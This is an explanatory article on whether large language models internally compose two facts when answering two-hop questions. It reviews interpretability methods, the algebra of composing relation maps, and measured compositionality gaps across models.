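# Whether language models compose relations internally when answering two-hop factual questions

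## Two-hop questions and the rival accounts of how a model answers them

A two-hop factual question, such as "What is the birthplace of the author of *Beloved*?", asks for a fact about something it describes but does not name. The first hop goes from the novel to its author, Toni Morrison, and the second goes from Morrison to her birthplace, Lorain, Ohio. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often answer such questions without first writing down who the author is. Researchers disagree about how they do this. The model may internally identify Morrison and then find her birthplace, or it may have stored a direct association between the novel and the town.

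The usual notation treats each relation as a function. Here *author* is the function r1 and *birthplace* is the function r2, and the question asks for r2(r1(e1)):

birthplace(author(*Beloved*)) = birthplace(Toni Morrison) = Lorain, Ohio

The expression works from the inside out, so r1 applies first even though "birthplace" comes first in the English sentence. The question names the source entity, e1 (*Beloved*), but not the bridge entity, e2 = r1(e1) (Toni Morrison). The answer entity, e3 = r2(e2), is Lorain. A one-hop question such as "What is the birthplace of Toni Morrison?" has the same answer but needs only r2. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation. It keeps to relations with a single answer or one clearly best-known answer because a function can return only one value, so "child of" would fail for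 Morrison, who had two children.

Which account is right also matters in practice, because engineers sometimes edit a single fact in a trained model. If the model works out two-hop answers from one-hop facts, correcting Morrison's birthplace should also correct its answer when asked where the author of *Beloved* was born. If it stores the two-hop answer separately, it will still give the old answer after the edit.

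### What a transformer does with the question

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, typically several thousand long, for each token position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the first layers, it encodes little more than the token itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

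Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately and appears to be a main site of factual recall. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested which part pushes the model towards its final answer on two-hop questions. In LLaMA 2 13B, a feed-forward update taken alone ranked the eventual answer first at some layer in 68.5% of the correctly answered cases, and an attention update did so in 28.8%. The feed-forward share was larger in all six models they studied, though attention's share was still substantial.

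In the prompt "The birthplace of the author of *Beloved* is", two positions matter most. The first is the end of "*Beloved*", the earliest point at which the model can identify Morrison, because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The second is "is", where the model has to produce the answer.

In a forward pass, a language model runs each of its layers once, in order, however hard the question is. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. The model processes positions in parallel, but a step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described this as a deadline in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, because the more layers a model spends processing its input, the fewer remain for turning it into a prediction. In a two-hop question, if the model identifies Morrison only at layer 20, it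 can't retrieve a birthplace stored only in the weights of layer 10 during that pass.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, removes the difficulty. Once the model has written "The author is Toni Morrison", the name is part of the text, so a new pass can use it from the bottom layer and only a one-hop question remains. The dispute is therefore about latent composition, in which the model combines two stored facts without writing down the bridge entity.

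### The rival accounts

More than one of the accounts below could be correct. Yang and colleagues think a large model's predictions are unlikely to come from a single algorithm. They expect the model to combine several pathways, ranging from matching words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. A model might also use a different method for a question about *Beloved* than for one about an obscure novel.

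On the compositional route, the model forms a representation of the bridge entity and uses it to reach the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write the strict version as a chain of functions, e2 = F1(e1, r1) and e3 = F2(e2, r2), with a different group of layers computing each function. If this version is correct, Morrison should appear in the hidden states at lower layers than Lorain. Replacing the internal representation of Morrison with that of Ernest Hemingway should change the answer to Oak Park, Illinois. The model should also be able to answer questions that combine two facts that never appeared together in its training text.

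Liu and colleagues favour a looser picture, in which the lower layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and attention in the upper layers extracts the relevant one. This picture does not require the bridge entity to appear before the answer, so it can differ from the strict chain on the order in which the two appear.

On the direct route, the model answers without using Morrison as an intermediate step. Biran and colleagues describe this possibility as the model treating the whole two-hop query as a single relation, here something like "author's birthplace", which links a novel directly to a town. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) likewise contrasts compositional processing with direct processing, which shows no readily detectable trace of the intermediate entity. If the model takes the direct route, experimenters should find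 no trace of Morrison before it answers "Lorain", or should find that altering the trace doesn't change the answer.

A shortcut lets a model reach the correct answer without combining the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds, using a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" without using the year, 1984, either because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts (a subject-object shortcut) or because "United States" is a common way to complete "the country of" (a relation-object shortcut).

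The terms "direct route" and "shortcut" overlap somewhat. "Direct route" describes the processing, while "shortcut" describes why a correct answer may not be evidence of composition. A memorised link from *Beloved* to Lorain is both. But a direct route can also be a general map from many novels to their authors' birthplaces, which still needs the whole question. Many shortcuts need only part of the question, so they can be detected by removing the rest. Biran and colleagues reran each of their 82,020 two-hop questions without the source entity ("The birthplace of the author is") and without the first relation ("The birthplace of *Beloved* is"), and discarded a question if the model still answered correctly. This removed roughly 10 to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

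A question that passes the test may still be answerable from memory, because a model might produce a memorised answer only when given the full wording. Yang, Kassner and their co-authors therefore searched about 4.8 billion public documents, as a proxy for the training text, and kept only questions whose source and answer entities never appeared in the same document. The *Beloved* question is useful as an illustration but not as a test, since this filter would remove it: almost any short biography of Morrison mentions both the novel and Lorain.

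### A weak claim and a strong one

"The model composes the two facts" can mean two things, and much of the evidence supports one without supporting the other.

The weak claim is that the model represents the bridge entity and uses it to reach the answer. The strong claim is that the model also processes the bridge entity as it would if the question had named it. Suppose that, on the one-hop question about Morrison's birthplace, the model applies some function, called a relation map, to its internal vector for Morrison and gets a vector for Lorain. Under the strong claim, the model answers the two-hop question by applying the same birthplace map to a Morrison vector that it produced itself. Biran and colleagues start from a hypothesis of this sort, that the model activates one "knowledge-extraction module" twice, and then ask in which layers each activation occurs.

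The weak claim can hold while the strong one fails. A model could have one birthplace operation in its lower layers for people named in the text, and a separately learned one in its upper layers for people it has inferred. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and found something close to this. The lower layers built a representation of the bridge entity, and the answers depended on it. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as the second hop of a training question. If that fact had appeared only in one-hop form, accuracy stayed near chance. They argue that on a one-hop question the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output and don't learn to retrieve facts, as two-hop questions require.

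The strong claim, unlike the weak one, implies that a model can use any one-hop fact it learns as the second hop of a two-hop question, with no further training.

### The compositionality gap

The standard behavioural measure is the compositionality gap, which Ofir Press and colleagues documented in 2022 in the GPT-3 models. Among questions whose separate hops a model answers correctly, it is the share whose two-hop version the model gets wrong. Suppose a model faces 250 two-hop questions and can answer both hops, asked separately, for 100 of them. It answers 60 of those 100 in their two-hop form. The gap is 40/100, or 40%. The other 150 questions do not count, because a model that cannot name the author of a novel has nothing to compose. Dividing by all 250 would give 16%, so it pays to check the denominator when comparing studies. (Measured gaps are large: Khandelwal and Pavlick report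 39 to 74% across the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models they tested.)

A gap well above zero shows that having both facts is not enough to answer the two-hop question, but it provides little evidence of how the model reached the 60 correct answers. A model that had memorised all 100 source-answer pairs would have a gap of zero without composing anything. Distinguishing between the possible routes requires some way of examining the model's internal computation.

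### Three tools for looking inside

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the output step that normally follows the last layer. It computes softmax(W · norm(h)), where h is the hidden state, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks tokens by their probability given that hidden state. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, demonstrates the method on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29.

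The lens works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so intermediate states stay in roughly the same format as the last one. This doesn't hold in early layers, where the readings are often gibberish. The lens can also only read out single tokens, so for a name like "Toni Morrison", researchers usually track the first token and hope that it stands for the whole name.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to describe a hidden state in words. The experimenter runs the original question, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at a placeholder in an unrelated prompt. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that lists a few entities, each with a short description, and ends in "x". When the saved state replaces the one at "x", the model then names and describes whatever the state encodes. The method works at early layers where the logit lens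 mostly fails.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that, with this method, the layers that run after the insertion can add information that the inserted state did not contain. This is a risk for two-hop questions. A natural description of *Beloved* is "a novel by Toni Morrison", so a state that encodes only the novel could still lead the second run to produce the author's name.

Activation patching intervenes on the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one of those states copied in. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The direction of copying matters. Inserting a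 state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. A negative result on necessity can mislead, because some models have backup components that take over when the main one fails. (Back-patching, a variant for testing whether the second hop starts too late, copies a later layer's state into an earlier layer of the same run.)

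Patching a whole hidden state cannot separate the compositional route from the direct one. Copying the state at "*The Old Man and the Sea*" into the *Beloved* question may well change the answer to Oak Park, but that state carries the novel as well as Hemingway, so a direct map from novels to towns would produce the same change. A better test replaces only the bridge entity. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a refinement of the logit lens to find the directions in the hidden state that correspond to single words. On a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they exchanged the "spider" component for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

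### Why a readable bridge entity may be an unused one

Without an intervention of that kind, finding "Morrison" in a hidden state is weak evidence that the model uses the name to find the birthplace. The name could be there because the model represents it whenever *Beloved* is mentioned. If it is just as readable when the question is about the novel's year of publication, its presence isn't evidence of how the model finds a birthplace. The model could also compute the name but recall the birthplace directly, without using it.

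The Anthropic paper gives a clear case of a model holding information without using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language. The word "Spanish" was readable in the hidden states at similar rates across several tasks, so a reading alone could not show which tasks used it. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" internally. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

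Failing to find the bridge entity also doesn't prove that the model skipped it. The logit lens detects only what a model stores in a format close to its output vocabulary, so it would miss a representation of Morrison in some other format. For this reason, Khandelwal and Pavlick, who rely mainly on the logit lens, repeated their readings with Patchscopes and added interventions before concluding that models answer some questions by the direct route.

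## What composing relation maps would require mathematically

The strong claim is that a model answers two-hop questions by applying one relation map to the output of another. This requires the second map to accept the first map's output as its input. Researchers have mostly modelled relations as translations, matrices or affine maps. For each of these, some short algebra shows what two hops would do to an entity's vector and where errors would come from.

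### Translations, matrices and affine maps

A translation adds a fixed vector w to whatever vector it receives. If "capital of" is a translation, the step from Poland to Warsaw has the same length and direction as the step from China to Beijing. Applying two translations in a row gives

(x + w1) + w2 = x + (w1 + w2)

If relations are translations, composing two of them means adding their vectors, w1 and w2. Since w1 + w2 equals w2 + w1, the result doesn't depend on which relation came first, which is clearly wrong for some pairs. The mother of a person's spouse is a mother-in-law, while the spouse of a person's mother is usually the father, yet adding the vectors gives the same result for both. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (Xu and Li, 2019) uses the similar pair "parent of" and "spouse of" to argue that a model of relations has to represent order explicitly.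 *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) gives another example, the mother of someone's father and the father of someone's mother.

Losing the order matters little for the question about *Beloved*, because a novel has no birthplace and so the reversed question makes no sense. Many two-hop factual questions are like this, so a model could answer them correctly using translations alone.

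A bigger problem is that a translation never sends two different inputs to the same output, since x + w = y + w only if x = y. *Beloved* and *Sula* have the same author, so no translation can be exactly right for both. The problem is worse for "spouse", because applying it twice should lead back to the original person. That requires 2w = 0, so w is zero and the translation maps each person to themselves. In practice, the output only has to be closer to the right entity's vector than to any other entity's, so a translation can still work approximately if the vectors for an author's novels are close together.

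A matrix W turns x into Wx, and two matrices compose by multiplication, as W2W1x. Here order usually matters. Let A rotate a point in the plane by 90 degrees anticlockwise, let B double its first coordinate, and start from x = (1, 0):

A then B: (1, 0) → (0, 1) → (0, 1), so BAx = (0, 1)

B then A: (1, 0) → (2, 0) → (0, 2), so ABx = (0, 2)

A matrix can also send several inputs, such as *Beloved* and *Sula*, to one output by mapping the directions in which they differ to zero. But for some pairs of matrices, the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. This is true of two rotations of the plane, and of two matrices that only stretch or shrink the coordinates. Xu and Li point out that several well-known models of relations allow only matrices of these kinds, so those models can't represent order if composing relations means multiplying their matrices.

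An affine map does both operations, f(x) = Wx + b. Substituting one into another gives

f2(f1(x)) = W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = W2W1x + W2b1 + b2

Translations are affine maps in which W leaves x unchanged, and plain matrices are the case b = 0. The middle term, W2b1, appears because the second matrix acts on the first map's constant as well as on the entity. In the reverse order, the constants would be W1b2 + b1, so two affine maps can give different results in different orders even if they share the same matrix.

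### How errors travel from one hop to the next

Any relation map that researchers estimate from a real model will be approximate. Suppose that the first map should return the bridge entity's vector e2 but misses it by a small amount d. The second map then returns

W2(e2 + d) + b2 = (W2e2 + b2) + W2d

so the error in the answer is W2d, plus whatever error the second map makes itself. In the example above, suppose that the first step returns (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1). B doubles the first coordinate, so the error grows from 0.1 to 0.2. An error in the second coordinate would have passed through B unchanged, and a matrix that shrinks the relevant direction would have reduced it. A translation passes the first error on at its original size.

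One remedy is to replace the intermediate vector with the nearest entity's vector before the second hop. If the entity nearest to (0.1, 1) is the one at (0, 1), this removes the error and B gives exactly the right answer. But it only helps if the nearest entity is the right one. If another author were at (0.3, 1), an output of (0.2, 1) would be replaced with that author's vector, increasing the error from 0.2 to 0.3 before the second hop.

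Writing the bridge entity down does something like this, because the model has to choose particular tokens. Within a single pass, nothing forces an approximate vector for Morrison to become the exact one, though the model's non-linear layers could learn to correct it.

### Path queries in knowledge graphs

Researchers studied this problem before large language models existed, using knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts of the form (Tad Lincoln, parent, Abraham Lincoln). To guess missing facts, they trained a vector for each entity and a translation or matrix for each relation. In *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) asked whether such maps could answer path queries, which follow several relations in turn. For example, "Where did Tad Lincoln's parents live?" is a path query of length two.

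In principle, relation maps can be composed without error. If every entity has its own coordinate and each relation's matrix has a 1 wherever the relation links two entities, multiplying the matrices counts the paths from the source entity to each possible answer. But the sample of the Freebase database that Guu and colleagues used has 75,043 entities, so a practical model has to represent them in far fewer dimensions, which makes the maps approximate.

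They compared training on single facts with training on paths of up to five relations. Their main measure was the average percentage of wrong candidates that the model ranks below a correct answer, so random guessing scores about 50%. On Freebase, a matrix model trained on single facts scored 85.3% at predicting missing single facts. On paths of two or more relations, it scored 49.3%, no better than guessing, even though every link in those paths was in its training data. Training on paths raised this to 82.1%. For the two-hop query "What is the religion of X's parents?", path training improved the score from 81.9% to 97.1%.

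Guu and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that build up along the path. Training on single facts stops adjusting a map once its output is closer to the right entity than to the wrong ones by a set margin. This is enough to rank answers, but the remaining error is carried into the next map. Penalizing the distance between the output and the right entity didn't help at any strength they tried, but training on paths did help.

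The results depended heavily on the data and the type of map. When trained only on single facts, the same kind of matrix model scored 96.9% on the equivalent paths in WordNet, a database of relations between words. Translations scored 85.3% on the Freebase paths, even though they ignore the order of the relations. Blaming matrices in general would therefore be too strong a reading.

Accurate single hops neither guarantee nor rule out an accurate chain. A language model probably falls between the two kinds of training, since its training text contains many facts stated singly and some chained together. The small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained had a similar weakness with facts they had seen only in one-hop form.

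### Estimating a relation map inside a language model

A language model has no explicit matrix for "author" or "birthplace", so researchers have to estimate one from its behaviour. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Hernandez and colleagues calculate its Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Near a particular subject s0, this gives the approximation

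F(s) ≈ F(s0) + W(s − s0) = Ws + b, where b = F(s0) − Ws0

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" averages W and b over eight subjects and applies the result to new ones. It also multiplies W by a constant (2.25 in GPT-J), because the model rescales its vectors as it processes them and the Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes.

A map's faithfulness is how often its top token matches the model's. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was lower when the map was replaced by a translation, which only adds a fixed vector to the state, so the matrix improves faithfulness. By inverting the map for "plays the instrument", the researchers could calculate how to edit the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Such edits tended to succeed for relations whose maps were faithful.

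But for company CEOs, no method they tried exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The worst relations were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers chose each map's layer and scaling using the same subjects that they scored. The first hop of the *Beloved* question also returns a person, so an affine map may describe it badly even if the model composes the two facts.

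Rohweder and colleagues also combined the constant term from the "capital" map with the matrix term from the "largest city" map, and tested the hybrid on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. It gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map. The constant alone gave none. In this case, the matrix seems to extract facts about the country, and the constant seems to select which one to report. If two relations did share a matrix W, their composite would be W²x + Wb1 + b2, and only the constant part, Wb1 + b2, would depend on which relation came first. However, the experiment covered just two pairs of relations, and the reverse swap worked less well, naming 8 largest cities instead of 12.

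Other evidence suggests that the maps are less specific than their names imply. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map for the gender associated with an occupation predicted the gender associated with a characteristic better than that relation's own map did. The paper concludes that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject. This complicates two-hop tests, because a map fitted to people's countries of birth might return "United States" when applied directly to *Beloved*, without using any information about its author.

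### Why two of these maps don't simply chain

In GPT-J, the input and output of such a map are both vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the "author" map's output can serve as the "birthplace" map's input. But it is the wrong kind of vector. The birthplace map takes a middle-layer state at the end of a person's name, which already encodes many facts about that person, while the author map returns a last-layer state, which serves to predict the next token.

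Hernandez and colleagues found signs that these formats differ. For "plays the sport of", the map worked on subject states from layers 7 to 17, but its faithfulness fell sharply in later layers. They suggest that later layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. Consistent with this, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers when they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the model had to predict the sport right after the athlete's name.

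The output may also fail to identify the bridge entity. Both measures of success in Hernandez and colleagues' study use only the answer's first token, and "Toni" could be the start of "Toni Morrison" or "Toni Braxton". In the dataset that Rohweder and colleagues used, 58% of the distinct fathers and 61% of the distinct mothers share a first token with someone else on the list. A vector that predicts the right first token might also encode the rest of the name, but these scores don't show that it does.

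To chain the maps, an experimenter could add a third map, C, that converts the late-layer state for Morrison into a middle-layer one, giving f2(C(f1(x))), or re-estimate the first map so that it ends in a middle layer. Guu and colleagues avoided the problem because their relation maps all take and return vectors in one shared space. They excluded models that never produce an intermediate vector, since such models have nothing to pass to the next relation.

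### Vector addition inside language models

One mechanism comes closer to having a shared space. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens on one-hop questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the top token at the final position was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward part of layer 19 made this change by adding a vector to the hidden state.

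They then tested whether this vector worked for other countries. They gave the model a meaningless repeating prompt, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", and replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland question. "Beijing" rose to the top of the predictions. Across the countries they tested, the right capital became the top token 21.3% of the time, and its average rank improved from about tenth to third. Similar vectors succeeded in 53.5% of cases for capitalising a word and 7.8% for putting a verb in the past tense.

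Here the country and its capital both appear at the same position, in a form that the logit lens can read, so a second addition could at least start from the first one's result. However, Merullo and colleagues tested only single steps and found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. That fits the algebra, since adding a fixed vector can't map two different inputs to the same output. Authors write many novels and towns have many natives, so neither hop of the *Beloved* question is one-to-one. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that hidden states also hold a lot of information unrelated to meaning, such as spelling, and that this arithmetic works only in the part that represents meaning.

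Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added a different kind of vector. They showed a model several examples of a task, such as countries paired with capitals, averaged the output of each of the few attention heads that mattered most, and summed these averages to get a function vector. Adding it to GPT-J's hidden state when the prompt contained only the query word raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

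A function vector acts more like an instruction than a translation, in that it leads later layers to map Poland to Warsaw rather than doing so itself. This is why it can handle antonyms, which a translation can't. A translation that took "hot" to "cold" and "cold" back to "hot" would have to be zero, as with "spouse".

Todd and colleagues then built vectors for composite tasks by addition and subtraction. To get the capital of the last country in a list, for example, they calculated

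last item's capital = copy last item + first item's capital − copy first item

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all eight composites. It compares a prompt with ten examples of the composite task, a function vector extracted from such examples, and a vector built by addition.

| Task, applied to the last item in a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Built vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
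| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |

The built vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks and beat the ten examples on three. But each composite task selects an item from a list and applies one transformation to it, and Todd and colleagues suspect that addition works because selection and transformation are different components of a task. Two factual relations are both transformations. The sum of the "author" and "birthplace" vectors would be the same in either order, so later layers would have to determine the order from the type of entity in the input.

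### The identification problem

The composite of two affine maps, W2(W1x + b1) + b2, is itself an affine map with matrix W2W1 and constant W2b1 + b2. A one-step process and a two-step process can therefore produce exactly the same outputs. If researchers fit a single affine map from the hidden states of novels to the birthplaces of their authors, and it predicted the model's answers perfectly, they still wouldn't know whether the model had used the author.

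The fitted matrix also doesn't determine the intermediate step. Rotating a point by 90 degrees and then doubling its first coordinate sends (x1, x2) to (−2x2, x1). Doubling the second coordinate and then rotating gives the same result for every point. But starting from (1, 0), the intermediate point is (0, 1) if the rotation comes first and (1, 0) if the doubling does. Including the connecting map C wouldn't help if C is affine, because the whole chain would still be affine.

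The knowledge-graph models show how this can happen. A person's birthplace is often where their parents live, so following "parents" and then "location" predicts "place of birth" fairly well. Guu and colleagues compared the matrix product for each of the 676 two-step paths in their Freebase data with the matrix for nationality. Training on paths brought a path's product closest to the nationality matrix when the path reliably predicted nationality. A model may therefore have learned a matrix as a single relation even if that matrix behaves like a product of two others.

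The storage required gives some reason to doubt that a model has a separate direct map for every pair of relations, since ten relations make 100 ordered pairs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calculates the size needed for a one-layer transformer with R relations and N entities. Without written steps, its constructions for k-hop questions need either vectors whose length grows as R^k log N or a feed-forward part whose width grows as N × R. With written steps, vectors whose length grows as R log N + k are enough. In experiments without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased, even with vectors of 256 numbers. However, a deeper model has other options, and it may need direct maps only for the few pairs that come up often.

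Testing how a model generalises can distinguish between accounts that a single fit can't. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes three ways to answer two-hop questions and what each would need from training. A lookup table answers only the two-hop questions that appeared in training. A model with separate functions for the two hops needs training examples that use the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. A model that reuses one function for both hops, which corresponds to the strong claim, needs only to have learned both facts, in any position.

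A more direct test of the strong claim would estimate a map for each hop from one-hop prompts alone, feed the first map's output into the second (after converting it to the right format), and compare the result with the model's answer to the two-hop question. Searches of the preprint literature found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere, such as on a research forum. Hernandez and colleagues evaluate one relation at a time. Christ and colleagues apply each map to other relations' subjects but never to another map's output. Khandelwal and Pavlick fit a single translation from the source entity straight to the two-hop answer, and find that models show less trace of the bridge entity on tasks where this translation fits well.

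The best test would use a pair of relations such as landmark to country and country to capital, where the bridge entity isn't a person and the second map is known to work well. A control would apply the second map directly to the landmark, to check whether it finds the capital without the first hop. A low score would be hard to interpret, because if each map were faithful 60% of the time and their failures were independent, both would succeed only 36% of the time, even in a model that composes the two relations. A high score would show that the one-hop maps are enough to reproduce the model's answers, but because of the identification problem, showing that the model gets them that way would require an intervention on the bridge entity.

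## Accuracy on two-hop questions with and without written steps

Researchers can study composition without looking inside a model by asking it two-hop questions built from facts it can state individually, first requiring an immediate answer and then letting it write out its steps. With written steps, strong models answer more than 90% of these questions correctly. Without them, accuracy has ranged from about 5% to more than 80%, depending as much on the kind of question as on the model.

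Ofir Press and colleagues first measured the compositionality gap in 2022. Their main test set, Compositional Celebrities, has 8,693 questions in 17 categories. Each question asks for a fact about a celebrity's country or year of birth (the bridge entity), such as the country's currency or the winner of that year's Masters golf tournament. For example, the answer to "Who won the Masters in the year Taylor Swift was born?" is Nick Faldo, because Swift was born in 1989 and Faldo won that year. The questions deliberately combine facts that are easy to find separately but that people rarely have a reason to write down together.

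Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes. For the two-hop questions whose individual hops a model answered correctly, they measured the gap, which is the share it still got wrong in two-hop form. Larger models answered more of the single-hop questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink. Suppose a small model answers both hops correctly for 100 questions and gets 60 of those right in two-hop form, while a large model answers both hops correctly for 200 and gets 120 right. The large model gives twice as many correct answers, but the gap is 40% for both. On this evidence, larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. The gap narrowed when the models wrote intermediate steps.

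### Newer models and a wider range of tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models and found that size does help, up to a point. Their prompts are terser than a written question. Each prompt contains ten solved examples, such as book titles each followed by its author's birth year, and then an eleventh title for which the model has to give the year. The prompt doesn't state the two relations, from book to author and from author to birth year, so the model has to infer them as well as apply them.

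Half of the 18 tasks chain two facts about the world, such as film to director to birth year, or product to company to chief executive. The others involve words, numbers or colours, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples for which it solved every hop did not correlate (r² = 0.00) with the share for which it also solved the composition. On three of the factual tasks, it composed fewer than ten answers correctly from hops it knew, even though one of these tasks, naming the founder of the university a person attended, covers almost 5,000 people.

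To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. For OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size narrowed the gap less than the one before, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. Only two of the four tasks are factual (park to country to capital, and book to author to birth year), so these percentages may not hold for factual questions alone.

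On the same pooled tasks, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly, and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation that could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before its answer. The equivalent pair from DeepSeek differed less, with 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons give only a rough idea of how much written steps help, because the models in each pair also differ in their training, and OpenAI has not published how it made o4-mini. It's better to ask one model the same questions with and without written steps.

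### Removing questions that a model could answer by association

Before making that comparison in their study of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues checked how often the celebrity and the answer in the earlier questions appeared together in training text. They searched one public training corpus, Dolma v1.5, and found at least one document mentioning both for 85% of the questions. All 468 questions about the capital of the celebrity's country of birth had such a document. Texts about Frida Kahlo, for example, often mention Mexico City because she lived there, so a model could name Mexico's capital without first identifying the country. Even among the Masters questions, 81% had a document mentioning both.

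One shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the association, since a document that only lists many names would also count. But the search covered a single corpus and not every form of each name, so it probably missed some pairs. Either way, a correct answer to one of these questions is weak evidence of composition.

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, SOCRATES, to avoid the problem. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and chose relations for which a chance connection between source and answer was unlikely. They ruled out relations with very few possible answers, such as a person's blood type. They also dropped questions whose source entity reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States, and questions whose answer is linked to the source by another well-known relation. Their example, which asks what country hosted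 the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, fails this last rule because the answer, the United States, is also where Johansson was born.

This left about 100,000 questions. The search for shared documents, now across six public corpora, cut them to 7,232. As a further check, the researchers repeated the search on the whole web with Google. Models still did well on the question types they had been good at before.

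After a model answers, Yang and colleagues discard any question that it still answers correctly when the source entity is missing, as Biran and colleagues do. They also discard answers that list several candidates, and answers such as "1984, United States", because a model that writes the year first has used a written step. Chat models tend to include explanations in their answers, so the prompt presents each question as a blank to fill in and includes an instruction not to write out any reasoning.

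Their measure, latent composability, is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both hops. It is what is left after subtracting the compositionality gap from 100%. Of 41 models, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4% and GPT-4o at 7.6%. That looks close to total failure, but the average hides a very large difference between types of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
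| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | National anthem of the country where a university is located | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | Winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

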